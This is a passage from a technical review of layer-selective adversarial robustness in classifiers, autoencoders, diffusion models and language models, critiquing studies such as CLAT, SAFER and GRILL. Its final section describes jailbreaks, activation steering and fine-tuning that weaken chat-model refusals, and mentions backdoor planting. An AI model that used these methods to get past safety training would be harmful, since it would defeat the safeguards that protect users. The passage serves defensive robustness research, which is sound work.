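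Correcting for a layer's overall scale isn't enough, because individual features can also be rescaled. In the two-layer example, we can replace $W_1$ with the identity and change the 0.1 in $W_2$ to 0.4. The output is still $x_1 + 0.4x_2$ for every input, so the network is as robust as before. But layer 1's gain falls from 4 to 1, and the same input attack displaces its features by 0.2 instead of 0.350. Dividing by the length of the clean features doesn't remove this difference, because that length is 1 in both versions. Features in a ReLU network can be rescaled in the same way by any positive factor.

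A researcher could remove the arbitrary scale by dividing each feature by its typical variation over clean images. But if a feature hardly varies on clean images, a tiny change in it would then look very large. Suri and Evans found near-constant neurons, which suggests that this would be a problem in practice.

The choice of attack also affects the measured sensitivity, because CLAT estimates the largest displacement at each layer by attacking the network's output. In the two-layer example, changing $x_2$ by the full budget of 0.2 displaces the features by 0.8 but lowers the output by only 0.08. The best attack on the output displaces the features by 0.350. Layer 1 therefore has a gain of 4 under the first attack and 1.75 under the second.

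In real networks, Khalooei and colleagues measured much higher relative displacement under PGD than under the single-step attack in every experiment. This matters only if the ranking changes, and the ranking can depend on which wrong class the attacker targets. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) compared attacks aimed at different classes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Across targets, the most sensitive neurons were much the same in the early layers but varied a lot in the late ones. This is one of the better arguments for defending early layers, since a single repair there might work against many targets.

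### A ranking that moves

The SAFER experiments provide the clearest support for a stable ranking. Using 50 images, Gopal and colleagues found the same five sharpest layers in DeiT-Tiny, in the same order, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette. They also report that certain layers in other transformers were repeatedly selected across datasets.

CLAT's rankings are less stable. Gopal and colleagues describe its selections on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as nearly identical. Of the 30 layers they list for CIFAR-10 (the top five in each of six networks), 13 also appear in the same network's list for CIFAR-100, and another 11 are one position away from a layer in that list. Neighbouring layers may well have similar functions. But CLAT trains only one layer in ResNet-18 and VGG-19, and the top layer changed with the dataset, from 11 to 12 in ResNet-18 and from 9 to 8 in VGG-19.

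Which layer is most sensitive can depend on the type of network. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) scores layers by their sensitivity to hardware faults instead of attacks. In ResNet-18, the first convolutional layer was the most sensitive, at 39.25 percentage points, compared with 15.89 for the next. In VGG-16 it was a classifier layer, and in MobileNetV2, a compact network for small devices, it was a set of middle layers. An adversary doesn't choose hardware faults, so these rankings may not match those for attacks, but they give little support to a general rule such as "protect the early layers".

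Task difficulty also seems to matter, though the evidence is confusing. Zhu and colleagues write that harder tasks leave a larger proportion of layers unimportant for robustness, but later in the same paper they write that every layer becomes more critical as the task gets harder.

A layer's rank may also depend on the stage of training at which it is measured. Khalooei and colleagues rank the layers of an ordinarily trained network, then use that ranking to choose which layer to penalise while training a new network adversarially. Siddiqui and Breuel give a reason to doubt that the ranking applies to the new network. They found that perturbed images produced unfamiliar features only in ordinary networks, and infer that the attacks that still succeed on a robust network work differently.

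Measuring sensitivity again during training is a reasonable answer. Recalculating the scores every ten epochs adds only about 0.4% to the training time for CLAT and 0.2% for SAFER. It also seems necessary, because CLAT with a fixed choice of layers did slightly worse than adversarial training alone on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

But this answer weakens Gopal and colleagues' original claim that some layers are critical because of inherent properties of the architecture. They also found that CLAT converged much more slowly without prior adversarial training, and took this as a sign that criticality emerges during that training. A layer can stop being critical because fine-tuning has repaired it. But the score only identifies a layer to train for the next ten epochs, and a designer can't assume that the same layer will need training in another network.

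### Lower scores and higher robustness

Lowering gains can make a network more robust. Limiting the gain of every layer, as in Parseval networks, gives a guarantee that lowering one layer's score does not.

Khalooei and colleagues report that their penalty made the relative displacement at the first layer of the MNIST network very low. But accuracy barely changed under attacks within the perturbation budget used in training, where it had little room to improve. It rose substantially only under attacks that exceeded that budget.

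Training can also lower measured sensitivity without removing the underlying weakness. Suri and Evans first tried to include their neuron score in the training loss, but this produced degenerate solutions in which the network had inflated class scores or extremely small weights. These changes make every neuron appear less sensitive because they enlarge the numerator of $\Delta_j$ or shrink its denominator.

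Their attempt to remove sensitive neurons was no more successful. Pruning the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3, while pruning nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. The sensitive neurons were apparently also the most important to the network's performance.

Amplifying fragile parts is no better justified. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) calls a filter in the first convolutional layer fragile if removing it lowers accuracy more than removing the average filter does. It proposes multiplying the fragile filters' weights by a factor above 1, so that an attacker would need a larger perturbation to disturb them. But this scales a filter's responses to the image and to the perturbation equally, so the perturbation still shifts the filter's output by the same proportion. The study also examined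 only the first layer, so it did not test the choice of layer.

The usual safeguard is to keep a classification loss in training, as CLAT does, so that the network can't lower its layer score without regard to classification. Suri and Evans also replaced their original penalty with one that discourages any single neuron from dominating a class score. These changes make the degenerate solutions less likely, but researchers still have to measure the whole network's robust accuracy, because a lower layer score doesn't by itself show that the network is more robust.

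### Compared with equal effort elsewhere

Suppose two layers multiply a perturbation by 3 and by 1.2, for a total of 3.6. If a given amount of training can cut either the first factor by 10% or the second by 25%, the total falls to 3.24 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. The second layer is the better choice for training, even though its sensitivity score is much lower. Sensitivity scores measure how much each layer amplifies a perturbation, but the defender also needs to know how easily training can reduce that amplification.

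The best evidence for choosing layers by score is that CLAT did better with the most critical layers than with the least critical, and that SAFER beat its random-layer control under AutoAttack. CLAT's random-layer control is harder to interpret because it did worse than no fine-tuning.

A control that trains the same number of layers as the proposed method may still train a very different number of weights. CLAT trains one layer in both VGG-19 and ResNet-18, but that layer holds 0.6% of the weights in VGG-19 and 5.2% in ResNet-18. Within a standard ResNet-18, a convolutional layer in the last group of blocks can have 64 times as many weights as one in the first group. A fair control would choose random layers similar in size to those the method selects, and tune the learning rate and the number of layers as carefully as for the proposed method.

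Scores measured one layer at a time may also be unreliable for combinations of layers. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 53.65% with the least critical layer alone, 52.47% with the two least critical layers together, and 52.35% with five layers. They point out that each score rests on the assumption that the other layers stay fixed. The rule that protects robust accuracy probably favoured the single-layer result here too, so the true difference may be smaller.

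The SAFER paper comes closest to comparing several scores on the same networks, but each method has its own training procedure as well as its own score. RiFT and CLAT failed on transformers, and SAFER might have outperformed them there because of sharpness-aware minimisation, regardless of which layers it trained. None of the studies in the table isolates the effect of the score by ranking the layers of one network by every score, then training each selection with the same procedure.

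Even a convincing comparison of scores wouldn't show what to do with the chosen layer. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds critical layers in language models. It recommends training them to adapt a model quickly to a new subject, but freezing them to make it harder to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.

A score doesn't have to find the best layer to be useful. Testing every layer of a 50-layer network would take 50 training runs, and a score that takes little compute and usually does better than chance would save most of them. This justifies using a score as a first guess, but a comparison with other layers still has to support the final choice.

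### Testing a defence whose target is known

Layer-selective fine-tuning, like Latent Adversarial Training, adds nothing to the finished network that could block a gradient. CLAT's gains on CIFAR-10 remained under AutoAttack.

But lowering sensitivity in one place can leave an obvious target there. Suri and Evans trained a VGG-19 with their revised penalty and attacked it through up to 16 of its most sensitive neurons, one at a time, counting the attack as successful if any attempt worked. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

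| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | Up to 4 neurons | Up to 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 99.9% | 74.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial training | 78.3% | 50.7% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 92.9% | 49.5% | 56.9% | 66.9% |

Under PGD, the penalty appears to match adversarial training while preserving almost all of the clean accuracy, but it no longer matches when the attack targets the sensitive neurons. PGD used 100 steps and 20 restarts, which is reasonably thorough by the usual standards, yet attacking four well-chosen neurons beat it. Against the adversarially trained network, the neuron attack did slightly worse than PGD. Suri and Evans also found that attacks made on an ordinary network transferred well to the one trained with the penalty, which is another reason to suspect that PGD was missing perturbations.

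*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several signs of this problem:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks transferred from another network succeed more often than direct ones.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy down to zero.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Increasing the budget doesn't increase the attacker's success.

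The CLAT and SAFER papers both rule out gradient masking because transferred attacks did less damage than direct ones, but that comparison checks for only one sign of gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend identifying the most important part of a defence and attacking it with a simple loss that reliably rises as the input gets closer to being misclassified. For a layer-wise defence, it is natural to start with the protected layer. An attacker can try to match that layer's features to those of an image from another class, or look for perturbations that act through the unprotected layers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one awkward component in this way, most of the multi-layer ensemble's apparent robustness disappeared. The attacker should also check the size of the gradients, because vanishing gradients can weaken attacks on both autoencoders and classifiers.

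Layer-selective fine-tuning changes only a few layers, so the original network closely resembles the fine-tuned one. Perturbations made against the original should therefore also be tested on the fine-tuned network, which takes little compute. If they succeed where direct attacks fail, fine-tuning has probably made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. The transfer tests that Gopal and colleagues report for CLAT used only networks with different architectures, so they do not rule this out.

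## Autoencoders and diffusion models

The networks discussed so far are classifiers, which fail when they choose the wrong label. Autoencoders and diffusion models produce images instead, so both failure and layer sensitivity need new definitions.

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder $\phi$ compresses an image $x$ into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent code. The decoder $\psi$ rebuilds the image from the code, so the output is $\psi(\phi(x))$. If layer $m$ outputs the code, the encoder is $h_m$ and the decoder is $g_m$ in the notation used for classifiers.

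A variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds randomness. For each number in the code, its encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model then draws the number as

$$z = \mu + \sigma\zeta, \qquad \zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The training loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions and distributions far from the standard normal. A random draw from the standard normal then usually decodes to a plausible image, so a VAE can also generate new images.

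A diffusion model generates images using a denoiser, a network trained to predict the random noise added to images. The model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, runs this process on a VAE's latent codes, which takes less computation than working on pixels. To edit a photograph, it encodes the photograph, adds noise to the code, removes the noise guided by a text prompt, and decodes the result.

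### Failure without a wrong label

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, gave a practical reason for attacking an autoencoder. In their example, two people share a VAE to send each other short codes instead of whole images. An attacker gives the sender a slightly perturbed picture of a kitten. The sender encodes it and sends the code, but the receiver's decoder turns it into a different picture, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

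Kos and colleagues tried three attacks. One pushed the reconstruction towards that of a target image, another pushed the latent code towards the target's code, and the third attacked a classifier they had trained on the codes. The classifier attack tended to give worse reconstructions than the other two, because the classifier sometimes assigned high confidence to codes unlike any in its training data, and the decoder couldn't turn these into plausible images.

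An attack on an autoencoder can therefore succeed by distorting the reconstruction or by displacing the latent code. An attack on an editing model can also spoil the edit, making it blurred, garbled or unrelated to the prompt. Researchers measure these failures with several scores. SSIM compares the structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. FID compares two sets of images and rises as they become less alike. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. None of these scores has a natural threshold for failure, so there is no equivalent of robust accuracy, and models can be compared only by degree.

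The measures can also give conflicting results. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked β-VAEs, in which a factor β multiplies the penalty on the code's distributions. With a larger β, attacks displaced the codes less, which suggests a more robust encoder. But the reconstructions of the attacked images still looked more like the target than like the original.

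A result in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) may explain this. Lu and Chen perturbed the codes directly in a related type of VAE and found that the decoder became more fragile as β rose. A larger β probably packs the codes closer together, so a smaller change to a code is enough to turn one image into another.

With image generators, it isn't always clear who the attacker is. PhotoGuard, Glaze and Mist add perturbations to pictures so that other people can't use diffusion models to edit them or imitate their style. An artist who uses one of these tools wants such edits to fail, so anything that makes the diffusion model more robust also weakens the artist's protection.

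Most of the ways to measure a layer's sensitivity still work without labels. Displacement and amplification never needed them. For downstream fragility, the experimenter can replace misclassification with the largest change in the output:

$$D_i(\epsilon_i) = \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon_i} \big\| g_i(h_i(x)+\delta) - g_i(h_i(x)) \big\|$$

Weight criticality and the retraining tests also carry over, with reconstruction error under attack replacing classification loss. Tracing how deep into the network the correct class survives does not carry over, because it requires classes. For their classifier attack, Kos and colleagues had to reintroduce classes by training a classifier on labelled latent codes.

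### When an autoencoder only looks robust

Limits on spectral norms deal with a layer's largest singular value. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, were concerned with the smallest ones. They call a layer ill-conditioned if its condition number is much larger than 1:

$$\kappa(W) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}(W)}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}$$

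Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer's weight matrix. If the matrix has a singular value of 0.001, the part of the gradient along that direction shrinks to a thousandth of its size. After several such layers, the gradient may be too small to guide the attack. The attacker then finds only a weak perturbation, and the model looks more robust than it is. This resembles gradient masking, although nobody added anything to the model to cause it.

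Autoencoders are especially prone to ill-conditioning. An encoder that reduces thousands of pixel values to a few hundred numbers must lose some input directions entirely, and training can also push the singular values for other directions towards zero.

In a purely linear network, a layer that shrinks the gradient in some direction to a thousandth of its size also shrinks a displacement in that direction by the same factor, so an attacker who ignores that direction loses almost nothing. Small gradients can hide serious damage only if the network responds weakly near the clean image and much more strongly further away, or if the gradients become so small that rounding errors swamp them.

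The remedy that Ramanaik and colleagues propose is an attack called GRILL (Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers). It measures the displacement $\delta_k$ after each layer $k$ and the distortion $\delta^*$ of the final output, using a distance $\Delta$:

$$\delta_k = \Delta\big(h_k(x'), h_k(x)\big), \qquad \delta^* = \Delta\big(f(x'), f(x)\big)$$

For a network with $n$ layers, the attack then looks for the permitted perturbation that maximises

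$$L_{\text{GRILL}} = \delta^* \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \delta_k$$

By the product rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{GRILL}} = \Big(\sum_k \delta_k\Big)\nabla\delta^* + \delta^* \sum_k \nabla\delta_k$$

If ill-conditioned layers make $\nabla\delta^*$ vanish, the second part can still guide the attack, because the gradient from an early layer passes back through only a few layers to reach the image.

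The attack is much like PGD, but it starts from a tiny random perturbation and updates it with the Adam optimiser. Ramanaik and colleagues used it to find both a universal perturbation for a whole set of images and a separate perturbation for each image.

They explain the product by saying that $\delta^*$ keeps influencing the attack, because it scales the gradients from the hidden layers. But if $\nabla\delta^*$ is exactly zero, this scaling changes only the gradient's length for a given batch, and Adam removes most differences in length. Dividing the gradient by the loss suggests another explanation:

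$$\frac{\nabla L_{\text{GRILL}}}{L_{\text{GRILL}}} = \frac{\nabla\delta^*}{\delta^*} + \frac{\sum_k\nabla\delta_k}{\sum_k\delta_k}$$

Because the attack maximizes the product of the output distortion and the total hidden displacement, doubling either one improves the objective equally, however large the features are. In a plain sum, the layers with the largest features would dominate. The product probably helps most when the output gradient is weak but still usable.

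### What GRILL found

Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on five autoencoders. NVAE is a deep VAE with latent codes at several levels, and DiffAE uses a diffusion model as its decoder. TC-VAE and β-VAE are smaller VAEs. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. MAE worked on ImageNet, and the other four models worked on photographs of faces. Each gain in the table is the increase in output distortion over the strongest older attack, for universal perturbations.

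| Model | Ill-conditioning | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Gain, no defence | Gain, with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Severe, in many layers | 0.025–0.05 | 38.11–56.66% | up to 101.99% |
| DiffAE | Severe, in the last encoder layer | 0.21–0.30 | 13.89–16.31% | up to 15.30% |
| TC-VAE | Mild | 0.04–0.07 | up to 12.66% | up to 34.96% |
| β-VAE | Mild | 0.04–0.07 | about equal | up to 77.59% |
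| MAE | Mild | 0.05–0.09 | about equal | none |

The defence in the last column moves each latent code towards more likely values before decoding. The attacks in that column were adaptive, since they included the defence in the loss.

Without the defence, the gains were largest in the two models with severe ill-conditioning, as the explanation predicts. But five models is a small sample, and TC-VAE gained almost as much as DiffAE despite its mild ill-conditioning. Ramanaik and colleagues accept that GRILL must have some other advantage on TC-VAE. The large gains for TC-VAE and β-VAE with the defence also suggest that ill-conditioning isn't the full explanation, because adding the defence didn't change the conditioning of their layers. Ramanaik and colleagues attribute these gains to the defence, which suppresses the older attacks more strongly than it suppresses GRILL.

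For NVAE and DiffAE, Ramanaik and colleagues compared GRILL only with attacks on the latent code, because decoding is slow in these models. They left out attacks on the output, which might have been a stronger baseline. They describe both GRILL and the latent-code attacks as working on the encoder alone. If so, $\delta^*$ can't have been the distortion of the reconstructed image, which the formula requires. DiffAE's budget of 0.21 is also very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it lets the attacker change each value by up to about 54 brightness levels, nearly seven times the usual 8.

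An ablation removed $\delta^*$ from the loss and just summed the hidden displacements. This weakened the attack on both NVAE and DiffAE, especially NVAE. Including more of NVAE's layers, from 30% to all of them, steadily increased the damage. Giving less weight to ill-conditioned layers also strengthened the attack on NVAE.

Gradients plotted during the attacks stayed tightly clustered around zero with the older attacks, but were larger and more spread out with GRILL. Multiplying two distances can make gradients larger without making them more useful, so their size alone is weak evidence. The distribution also became less sharply peaked, which is better evidence because rescaling can't cause that.

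The same attack seems to work on models that answer questions about images. Ramanaik and colleagues tried it on Gemma 3 (4.3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (8.3 billion), both of which had many ill-conditioned layers. They treated the models' hidden states as the layers and the scores for the next word as the output. On 300 images, GRILL changed the meaning of Gemma 3's answers more than five other attacks did. For Qwen 2.5 they give only examples, because a full test would have taken too much computation. They note that the older attacks matched GRILL at larger budgets.

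The budgets for these two models were tiny, and the paper reports them inconsistently. It lists 0.0005 to 0.0009 for Gemma 3 and 0.001 to 0.005 for Qwen 2.5, but later gives limits of 0.002 and 0.0006, so it has probably swapped the models. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.0006 is about 0.15 of one brightness level. Saving the perturbed picture as an ordinary image file would round such a change away. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the models' sensitivity than of a practical attack.

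GRILL tests robustness but doesn't improve it. It also doesn't identify the layer responsible for a vulnerability, since its standard version gives every layer's displacement the same weight. An ill-conditioned layer isn't necessarily a good one to repair. If a layer has singular values of 5 and 0.001, raising the 0.001 to 1 would make attacks easier to find without making them less harmful. Lowering the 5 would limit how much the layer can enlarge a perturbation, but it wouldn't strengthen the weak gradients.

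### Do defences for autoencoders choose layers?

Lu and Chen began by training VAEs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and attacking the latent codes with PGD. On MNIST, they could make the decoder output an almost completely black image. This is the autoencoder version of the hidden-layer attacks on classifiers. The usual objection to those attacks is that no permitted image may be able to produce the perturbed features. It matters less here because someone who intercepts a transmitted code can change it directly.

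Their defence trains only the decoder on attacked codes:

1. Update the whole VAE on a batch of images in the usual way.
2. Perturb the codes of those images to distort the reconstructions as much as possible.
3. Update the decoder alone, so that it rebuilds the original images from the perturbed codes.

The trained decoder was clearly more robust as measured by LPIPS, a score that approximates how different two images look to people. It scored better on SSIM only under small attacks and worse under large ones. Lu and Chen think this reversal occurred because they trained it with a budget of 0.05 but tested it with much larger budgets. Their attack was also crude, and a finer one might do more damage. Unless they changed the default setting, each step moved every number in the latent code by 1, which is more than most of the budgets allowed in total.

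This defence follows from a measurement, but only coarsely. An attack on the code can do harm only through the decoder, so the decoder was the obvious part to train. Lu and Chen didn't compare the decoder's individual layers or check whether training the encoder would have helped.

Hierarchical VAEs have codes at several levels, which gives a finer choice of where to attack. Kuzina and colleagues attacked NVAE by pushing an image's codes towards those of a target at the top 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels. They measured similarity with a version of SSIM computed at several image scales.

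| Top levels attacked | Similarity to the clean reconstruction | Similarity to the target's reconstruction | Displacement of the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 270 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 281 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 328 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 803 |

The attack worked best on the top one or two levels, where it could copy broad features of the target such as hairstyle and face direction. Attacking eight levels displaced the codes most but changed the reconstruction least, another case in which displacement predicted damage poorly. The displacement may be larger partly because it is summed over more levels. The test used only 15 original images and three targets.

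Ramanaik and colleagues found that their attack, GRILL, became stronger when it included more of NVAE's layers. This difference may arise because the other attack has to match a target at many levels at once, which is hard, while GRILL only has to move the features away from their original values.

These results suggest protecting the top levels first, but Kuzina and colleagues didn't build a defence. They also describe earlier work by Willetts and colleagues, who found that a hierarchy of up to five levels added no robustness by itself and combined the hierarchy with a different training objective.

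Certified training for VAEs doesn't target particular layers either. In *Provably robust deep generative models*, Condessa and Kolter (2020) define failure as a fall in the likelihood the model assigns to an image. They pass intervals through every layer of the encoder and decoder to bound how far a permitted perturbation can lower a standard estimate of this likelihood. For example, if two features $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then $a - b$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Training then improves the worst case for the whole model.

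The intervals can be much too wide, for the same reason that the product of spectral norms can be too high. If $a$ and $b$ always move together, their difference never changes, but the calculation still allows for a change of 0.2 either way. In principle, the layer where the intervals widen most could be a target for repair. Condessa and Kolter don't use the intervals that way, and their method trains all the layers together. The extra robustness lowers the likelihood of clean images.

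### Is the encoder or the denoiser the weak part?

Studies of latent diffusion models compare modules, such as the encoder and the denoiser, more often than individual layers. Two studies from 2023 reached opposite conclusions about which module is more vulnerable.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, attacked eight parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each part, they searched for an image perturbation that changed that part's output as much as possible, then had the model edit the perturbed image. They used 15 attack steps and a perturbation budget of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. Lower scores in the table mean more damage.

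| Part attacked | Match with the prompt (CLIP) | Similarity to the edit of the clean image (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.74 | 1.000 |
| None, random noise added | 34.18 | 0.198 |
| Encoder | 33.82 | 0.226 |
| Layer after the encoder | 34.54 | 0.250 |
| Denoiser: ResNet blocks | 29.89 | 0.076 |
| Denoiser: feed-forward layers | 31.72 | 0.096 |
| Denoiser: self-attention | 32.37 | 0.108 |
| Denoiser: cross-attention | 34.48 | 0.250 |
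| Layer before the decoder | 33.17 | 0.169 |
| Decoder | 34.14 | 0.223 |

The denoiser's ResNet blocks were the most vulnerable part by both scores. Cross-attention, which brings in the prompt, was among the least vulnerable, perhaps because the prompt affects it more than the image does.

The ranking was less clear in other models. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, attacking the layer before the decoder reduced the match with the prompt slightly more (CLIP score 27.61) than attacking the ResNet blocks (27.98). In the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which redraws only part of an image, attacking the encoder reduced the match with the prompt most, but attacking the ResNet blocks still changed the image most.

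Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, concluded that the encoder is the weak part and the denoiser is robust. They give three pieces of evidence:

- After an attack on the image, the latent code had moved up to ten times as far as the pixels, on scales adjusted to make the two comparable.
- Encoding a perturbed image and decoding it again, without the denoiser, produced much the same defects as a full edit.
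- When they perturbed the code directly, with a budget nearly ten times the one for pixels, the denoiser's noise predictions still looked reasonable.

In the terms used for classifiers, the encoder had high amplification and the denoiser had low downstream fragility. Few of the classifier studies measured both properties in the same network.

Xue and colleagues then used the finding to make attacks faster and reduce their memory use. An attack on the whole model normally sends its gradient back through the denoiser. They left out the denoiser's derivative, which cut the time per image from about 65 seconds to 30 and halved the memory, with little loss of attack strength. If the derivative had contained important information about how to fool the model, leaving it out should have weakened the attack more.

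The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because in both the perturbation enters through the image and has to pass through the encoder. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attack the denoiser's ResNet blocks by choosing the image perturbation that disturbs them most, but the encoder may still cause most of the amplification. Their result identifies a good target for the attacker's loss without separating the denoiser's own weakness from the encoder's.

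Their attack on the encoder also seems to have been weak. It changed the edits less than random noise did, as measured by SSIM. The version of PhotoGuard that Xue and colleagues tested also attacks only the encoder, but it pushes the code towards that of a chosen pattern. With 100 steps and a smaller budget of 16/255, it raised the FID of edits from 62–84 to 342–375. AdvDM, which attacks the denoiser's predictions, raised it to 252–297. A better attack on the encoder might have reversed the ranking in the first study.

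The evidence that the denoiser is robust also has gaps. Xue and colleagues judged it by its noise predictions at sampled steps, but small errors could build up over the many steps of an edit. They also take its weak, unstable gradients as a sign of robustness. GRILL is a reason for caution, since weak gradients can also mean that the attack failed to find a damaging perturbation.

A later comparison supports the encoder explanation. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) ran similar attacks on diffusion models that work directly on pixels, without an encoder. At a budget of 8/255, the FID of edits rose from 45 to 179 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 109 to 110 for the pixel-based Guided Diffusion and from 186 to 188 for the first stage of DeepFloyd IF, which is also pixel-based. Xue and Chen suggest that a little more noise has little effect on a denoiser trained on noisy images.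 But these models also differ from Stable Diffusion in architecture and training, so the missing encoder isn't the only possible cause. The attacks were also developed for latent models, and better ones designed for pixel models might still work.

### From a weak module to a defence

Xue and Chen used their result to clean perturbed images before they reach the latent model. Their method, PDM-Pure, adds a little noise to an image and removes it with a pixel-based diffusion model, which should also remove the perturbation. Edits of unprotected images had an FID of 166, which rose to 297 when the images were protected with AdvDM. Cleaning the protected images with DeepFloyd IF lowered the FID to 161. Cleaning them with a latent diffusion model left it at 300, as one would expect if that model's own encoder is vulnerable. The defence is based on a measured weakness, but it cleans the encoder's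 input rather than changing its weights. The perturbations came from existing tools that were not designed to withstand this cleaning.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, repair the encoder itself. They take Stable Diffusion's VAE, freeze the decoder and give the encoder adversarial training. For each batch, PGD finds perturbed images $x'$ that the VAE reconstructs badly, within a budget of 8/255. The trainer then updates the encoder to lower

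$$\|\psi(\phi(x')) - x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(\psi(\phi(x')), x\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{orig}}$$

The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction of the clean image from the perturbed one. The last, $L_{\text{orig}}$, penalises changes to the codes of clean images, so that the existing denoiser can still use them. Training took 5,000 steps of 20 images each, or one pass through 100,000 images.

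To test the new encoder, Lee and colleagues edited 100 images with and without protective perturbations and compared the two sets of edits using FID. A lower FID means the protection had less effect.

| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.42 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.50 |
| Glaze | 86.40 | 57.32 |

The reconstruction of clean images didn't suffer much. On photographs from the COCO dataset, FID improved from 8.79 to 7.92, while LPIPS got slightly worse, from 0.14 to 0.15. Without the penalty on changed codes, FID rose to 15.46. But a weaker penalty gave more robustness, so the choice of $\alpha$ is a compromise between protecting clean images and resisting attacks.

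These tests measure resistance to existing tools, and the main experiments include no attack designed for the hardened encoder. Anyone with that encoder's weights could easily set one up by running PGD against it. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, and such an attack would test this.

Lee and colleagues trained the encoder as a whole and didn't rank its layers. They froze the decoder to keep the VAE compatible with existing diffusion models, not because a measurement had shown the encoder to be weaker. This choice is consistent with the evidence from Xue and colleagues but doesn't test it. A test would also require hardening the denoiser with similar effort and running new attacks on both versions.

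Some defences target a specific module to counter adversarial prompts rather than perturbed images. AdvUnlearn (2024) applies adversarial training to the text encoder, which processes the prompt, to stop users from restoring a concept that developers have removed from the model.

None of the defences against perturbed images and codes described here is based on measuring individual layers and then repairing those that score worst. Lu and Chen come closest. They measured the decoder's fragility and then trained the decoder, but they treated it as a single unit and did not compare it with an alternative. For diffusion models, separate groups did the measurement and the repair, and both concern an encoder with many layers. None of these studies tested whether hardening only some of those layers would be enough.

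## Language models

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so text cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each later layer adds its output to that vector. After the last layer, the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next.

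An attacker who wants to change a prompt has to replace whole tokens, so PGD's small steps don't work on text directly. Text also has no standard perturbation budget, because a rewritten prompt can be much longer than the original and share few of its words. After the embedding layer, however, the features are numerical, and PGD can attack them much as it does in an image classifier.

A chat model fails differently from a classifier, by answering requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Most of the defences here are meant to keep those refusals working. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. This rate is less exact than a classifier's robust accuracy because researchers usually rely on a list of refusal phrases or another language model to judge whether a reply counts as an answer.

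### Three threats to the same refusal

A model may answer a request it should refuse for several reasons:

- A user rewrites the request to get past the refusal, which is a jailbreak. The model's weights stay the same.
- Someone who controls the running model adds a vector to its activations.
- Someone fine-tunes the model on data that weakens its refusals. The weights change, and afterwards a plain harmful request may be enough.

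A layer that matters for one of these threats may not matter for another. Suppose one layer recognises harmful requests. Freezing it during fine-tuning stops the new data from damaging its weights, but doesn't make it better at recognising rewritten prompts. Retraining the layer on rewritten prompts might improve it, but later fine-tuning could undo this.

### Freezing a band of layers

Li, Yao and colleagues tried to preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024). They first looked for the layers where a model begins to treat harmful questions differently from ordinary ones. They put 100 ordinary and 100 harmful questions into the same template, whose last token never changes. That token starts with the same vector for every question, so any later difference in its vector must come from the layers.

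At each layer, the researchers measured the angle between the last token's vectors for pairs of questions. In the early layers, the angle between an ordinary question and a harmful one was about the same as between two ordinary ones. From some middle layer on, the angle for ordinary–harmful pairs grew larger than for ordinary pairs, and then the difference levelled off. The three models they could check before safety training showed no such difference.

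To find the exact edges of this band, they multiplied the weights of a run of layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 questions the model refused. The questions sounded alarming but were harmless, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They used harmless questions because the models already refused most harmful ones, which left little room for change. In Llama-2-7b-chat, multiplying the weights of layers 6 to 14 by 1.15 raised the number of refusals from 169 to 297. When they included layer 5, the number fell to 189. They settled the upper edge before adjusting the lower one, so they may have missed a better combination.

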